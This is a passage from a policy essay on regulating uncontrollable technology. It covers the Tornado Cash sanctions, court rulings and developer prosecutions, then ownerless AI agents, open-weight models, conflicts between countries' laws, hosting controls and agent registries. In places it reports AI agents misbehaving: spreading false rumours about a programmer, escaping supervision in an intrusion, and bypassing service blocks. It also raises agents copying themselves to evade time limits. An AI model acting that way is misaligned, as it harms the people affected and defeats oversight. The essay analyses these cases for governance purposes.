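OFAC relied mainly on a 1977 statute that lets the president block property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. In November 2024 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* that immutable smart contracts are not property. Judge Don Willett (2024) reasoned that property must be capable of being owned, and that an owner can normally exclude others. Nobody could exclude anyone from the pools, so even the North Koreans could still withdraw their money.

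The lower court had compared the contracts to a vending machine, which makes a standing offer to anyone who puts in a coin. Willett replied that a vending machine has an owner who can unplug it. He also rejected the argument that the contracts were a service, reasoning that they were only a tool for providing one. He acknowledged that leaving uncontrollable technology outside OFAC's authority has drawbacks, but thought only Congress could change the statute. OFAC lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

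The ruling gives developers who want to avoid sanctions a reason to give up the means of fixing mistakes and stopping criminals. The law firm BCLP notes in *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash* that the ruling probably does not protect networks whose organisers keep some control. Bloomberg Law's opinion article *‘Smart Contracts’ Ruling Forces a Blockchain Development Rethink* warns that developers who keep the power to upgrade a contract may bring it back under OFAC's authority. Legislatures can counter this incentive by requiring such contracts to remain amendable, and the article describes legislation that does so for some organisations.

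### What the sanctions achieved

The sanctions greatly reduced the use of Tornado Cash, even though OFAC could not stop the software and eventually lost in court. Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone (2025), in *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools*, counted Tornado Cash deposits and withdrawals on three blockchains. Before the sanctions, Ethereum users made an average of over 3,800 deposits and 2,200 withdrawals a week. Within a month of the sanctions, Tornado Cash activity on all three blockchains fell by more than 90%. It had recovered little, if at all, by June 2025, three months after OFAC lifted the sanctions.

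Other measurements show smaller but still large falls. *Regulating Decentralized Systems* (Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues, 2024), published by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, found that transaction volume fell by about 72%. *On How Zero-Knowledge Proof Blockchain Mixers Improve, and Worsen User Privacy* (2022) found that daily deposits fell by about 83%, but that 487 addresses still deposited about $62.6 million in the first eight weeks, an average of nearly $130,000 each.

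In one of the two longer studies, Cristodaro and colleagues report that the Ethereum pools lost more than two-thirds of their value within 18 months. In the other, Brownworth and colleagues found that every pool except the one for the largest deposits came to hold more than before. Both findings could be right, because one deposit in the 100-ether pool is worth as much as 1,000 deposits in the 0.1-ether pool, so losses in the largest pool could outweigh gains in the others.

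If so, the sanctions may have inconvenienced large launderers more than people hiding small sums. Someone with 10,000 stolen ether could hide it with 100 deposits in the largest pool, but would need 100,000 deposits in the smallest. That is nearly three times as many as the smallest pool received from its launch to June 2025. This evidence is only suggestive, because the large average deposit in the first eight weeks shows that some people with a lot of money kept using the pools.

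Lawful users probably left in greater numbers than criminals, which would have given the remaining criminals fewer people to hide among. Suppose a pool has 1,000 users, of whom 250 are criminals, and sanctions drive away 90% of the lawful users but only half of the criminals. That leaves 75 lawful users and 125 criminals. The criminals' share rises from 25% to 62.5%, but each of them now hides among 200 people instead of 1,000. The 675 lawful users who left also lose some privacy.

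### Refusing to process transactions

People and companies still have to add transactions to the blockchain, and they can refuse. Ethermine had processed more Tornado Cash transactions than any other miner, but it stopped processing them entirely after the sanctions. Companies called builders later took over much of the work of assembling transactions into blocks. Brownworth and colleagues found that some large builders began leaving out Tornado Cash transactions after a lower court upheld the sanctions in August 2023. Two builders then produced over half of the blocks that still included them.

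These refusals caused little delay. Ethereum adds a block about every 12 seconds, so if one block in ten accepted Tornado Cash transactions, a user would wait about two minutes on average, and if one in a hundred did, about 20 minutes. To stop the pools, nearly every builder in the world would have had to refuse.

Some builders kept including Tornado Cash transactions in their blocks, even though these blocks generally earned lower fees than others. Brownworth and colleagues conclude that these builders acted on principle rather than for money.

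### Prosecuting the developers

Software cannot be prosecuted, so Dutch and US prosecutors charged three of Tornado Cash's developers. Dutch police arrested Alexey Pertsev in August 2022, and in May 2024 a court sentenced him to 64 months in prison for laundering $2.2 billion. According to Crypto Valley Journal's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm fights for acquittal in court*, the judge considered Tornado Cash a tool intended for criminals. US prosecutors charged Roman Storm and Roman Semenov in 2023.

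In August 2025 a New York jury convicted Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, which carries up to five years in prison. The jury could not agree on two other, more serious charges, conspiracy to launder money and conspiracy to violate sanctions. Crypto Valley Journal's *Tornado Cash* reported in August 2026 that the judge had scheduled a retrial on those charges for 26 April 2027. She had not yet decided whether to overturn Storm's conviction.

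At a hearing in April 2026, the judge asked the prosecutor whether merely creating Tornado Cash was a crime. The prosecutor said no, but suggested that maintaining it could be. Prosecutors argue that Storm deployed and updated the software and collected millions in fees while knowing that sanctioned hackers used it. His lawyers rely on a Supreme Court ruling from March 2026 that an internet provider is not liable for its customers' copyright infringement merely because it knows about the infringement.

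The US case therefore depends heavily on what Storm kept doing after the launch. A developer who released similar software and did no further work on it would be harder to convict. A Justice Department official has said the department will not authorise new prosecutions over truly decentralised software that only automates transfers between users. As with sanctions, developers are safer if they give up control completely.

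Courts have less trouble applying the law to mixers that someone runs. In September 2026, a federal appeals court upheld the conviction of the operator of Bitcoin Fog, another mixer (Keely, 2026, *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction*).

### Agents without an owner

Jordi Weinstock, who teaches at Harvard Law School, has worked with the law professor Jonathan Zittrain and the AI scientist Joshua Joseph to develop a way to classify AI agents. Their system, described in Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, has four classes named after canines, based on how dangerous an agent is and whether a person or organisation can answer for it.

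| | Someone is accountable | Nobody is accountable |
|---|---|---|
| Less dangerous | Pomeranian | Fox |
| More dangerous | Pit bull | Wolf |

In Harvard Gazette's *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf*, Weinstock compares AI systems to animals. Air Canada's chatbot was a Pomeranian, because the passenger knew whom to sue. Military AI is an example of a pit bull. His example of a fox is an agent that spread false rumours about a programmer who had rejected its code. A wolf is an agent that empties someone's cryptocurrency wallet and has no clear owner.

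Weinstock expects agents to become ownerless in two ways. Agents may delegate to other agents through so many layers that nobody can trace an action back to a person. Or someone may start an agent and forget about it, leaving it running with no useful task.

The Hugging Face intrusion does not seem to be a version of the wolf scenario, although Harvard Magazine treats it as one. The agents were dangerous and had escaped supervision. But OpenAI had started them, ran them on computers it could control and later accepted responsibility for investigating them, so a regulator would have known which company to call.

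AI agents that no one controls may still be easier to stop than Tornado Cash. Thousands of computers keep identical copies of its contracts, and users pay for each transaction. An AI agent needs substantial computing power on particular machines, and someone has to pay for it. A law could require every agent to stop after, say, 30 days unless its owner renewed its authority. This would stop most forgotten agents, but not one that could copy itself onto new machines and remove the time limit.

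Values matter more once an agent has no owner, because they may be its only restraint. An agent that follows the law would be safer than one that does not, but if it were abandoned, it might not be updated when the law changes. If it also cared about the people it affected, it could avoid some harms its old rules did not cover. It could also shut itself down if it realised nobody was supervising it, but a developer could build in that behaviour without giving it complete values.

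### Models that anyone can retrain

Anyone can download an open-weight model, one whose developer has published its weights, then run it privately and train it further. As an example of a fox, Weinstock and his colleagues use an openly available language model that thousands of people have modified. The developer cannot recall the copies, just as nobody can recall Tornado Cash's contracts.

A user can train such a model to stop refusing illegal requests. The training data need not even concern the laws those requests would break, as Ye and Steinhardt showed with their badly behaved agents. Retraining can also remove moral values the developer built in, so value alignment has no clear advantage here.

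Rules for closed models, which developers keep on their own servers, still leave some time to prepare. Epoch AI, which tracks model capabilities, estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. The gap differs between tasks and may have changed since. If the gap is three months and a closed model learns to find a new class of software flaw in January, defenders have until about April to find and repair those flaws before anyone can use an unrestricted model to exploit them. Three months is short compared with the eight months the EU took just to postpone part of its AI Act.

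The law can do the most before a model is released, while one company controls the only copies. A legislature could require tests that include deliberate attempts to retrain the model for crime. Liability is more limited after release. Weinstock's group would still hold a creator liable for intentionally sharing a malicious model or for extreme carelessness, but not a developer who took reasonable care and misjudged the model's risks.

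### Whose law an agent follows

Even an agent that has an owner and reliably respects the law may be subject to several countries' laws at once. Kolt and colleagues list the places whose law might apply, including those of the developer, the server, the user and the people affected. They also ask who should choose among these laws. An agent could use location data to estimate where its user is, or rely on a contract that names the governing law. But users can disguise their location, and people who never signed the contract did not agree to its choice of law.

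Suppose a clinic in one country asks its purchasing agent to buy antibiotics from a wholesaler in another. The clinic has 20 packs, and its country requires clinics to hold at least 80, so it needs 60 more. The wholesaler's country has a shortage and forbids any buyer to take more than 30 extra packs, because each further pack could leave a local patient untreated. The agent's developer and server are in two other countries, which have no rules about stockpiling.

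If the agent follows the developer's law or the server's, it may buy all 60 packs. The server's law is an especially poor choice, since a company could change which rules bind its agent by renting a server in another country. The clinic's law requires the agent to buy all 60, which could leave 30 foreign patients untreated. Under the law of the patients' country, the agent may buy only 30, but the clinic would then break its own country's law.

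Following the strictest law would work if one country forbade the purchase and the other allowed it, but not if one required what the other forbade. This rule would also let the most repressive government restrict agents everywhere. For example, an agent might refuse to help a journalist in a free country criticise a dictator because the dictator's law bans such criticism.

The agent should probably buy 30 packs, look for the other 30 in a third country and tell the clinic about the conflict. If nobody else has any to sell, the clinic can ask its own regulator for an exemption. Fuller values might make the agent care equally about patients in both countries, but they would not determine which patients should go short or who is entitled to decide.

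In practice, the wholesaler would probably settle the matter by refusing to sell more than 30, because it has to obey the law where it operates, whichever law the agent follows.

### Payments, hosting and chips

A government can use other companies in the same way as the wholesaler. Banks, for instance, can block an agent's payments. Cryptocurrency weakens this control, because an agent with its own wallet does not need a bank. The North Korean hackers eventually needed to exchange their cryptocurrency for ordinary money, which gave authorities a chance to intervene. But an agent that only wanted to rent more computers might find a supplier that accepts cryptocurrency.

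Control over hosting acts more directly on the agent. Weinstock says that only a lack of computing power and hardware limits the number of agents. A hosting company can check its customers' identities and switch an agent off. But one careless host may be enough to keep an agent running, much as a few willing builders kept Tornado Cash usable. Other hosts could at least block traffic from the careless one, which would be easier than identifying each agent.

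Hosting controls would affect large models more than small ones. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, needs about 1,000 gigabytes of memory. Eight specialised chips with 140 gigabytes each could hold it, but an ordinary home computer could not. A model with eight billion parameters needs only about 8 gigabytes and can run on a gaming computer. As small models improve, a growing number of dangerous abilities will be available on home computers, beyond the reach of hosting controls.

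Governments can also restrict sales of advanced chips, which few companies can make. That could limit how many powerful agents a hostile group runs. But a seller cannot tell from a chip how it will be used, and chips already sold keep working, so these restrictions do little to stop an agent that is already causing harm.

### Registering agents

Weinstock proposes digital "dog tags" that record an agent's identity, owner, permissions, capabilities and authority. A tag would help the programmer who suffered the false rumours find someone to complain to. Australian officials could also have used one to find out whom to contact about the agent that reportedly bypassed blocks on the Medicare statistics service.

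Criminals could steal or forge tags, and registration will not make their agents honest. Banks and websites would therefore have to verify each tag with the registry and refuse agents without a valid one. They could start by requiring tags for risky actions, such as moving large sums, because requiring one to read a public page would burden many harmless users for little benefit.

The registry would also create a record of what people use their agents for. The man who donated to Ukraine through Tornado Cash had good reason to avoid such records. The registry could reduce this danger by showing websites only that an agent has an accountable owner and releasing the owner's name only under a court order.

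Weinstock suggests that agents nobody can trace could have legal liability similar to a corporation's, and that government funds or industry-funded pools could compensate victims. A pool would help victims even if the agent had emptied its wallet. It would do little to prevent harm unless each company's contributions depended on how carefully it kept track of its agents.

### Rules that cross borders

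A country can also apply its rules to conduct abroad. This works best against companies that want customers in that country and people who might travel to it. The EU's AI Act, for example, covers foreign developers that put their systems on the EU market. But such rules do little against a developer who has no business in the country and lives somewhere that will not extradite him. They can also create conflicts like the clinic's if two countries give the same agent incompatible orders.

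A treaty could settle some of those conflicts in advance. Its members might agree to give priority in most cases to the law of the place where the harm occurs, to recognise one another's agent registries, and to require hosting companies to act on urgent shutdown requests from other members. Shutdown requests would need safeguards, because a government could use them to silence critics abroad.

Countries that profit from crime would have little reason to join. North Korea uses stolen cryptocurrency to fund its weapons programmes, so it would be unlikely to agree to shut down agents that steal more of it. Treaty members could still refuse payments, chips and network connections to hosts outside the treaty. To have much effect, the treaty would need to include most of the countries where those hosts buy equipment and find customers.
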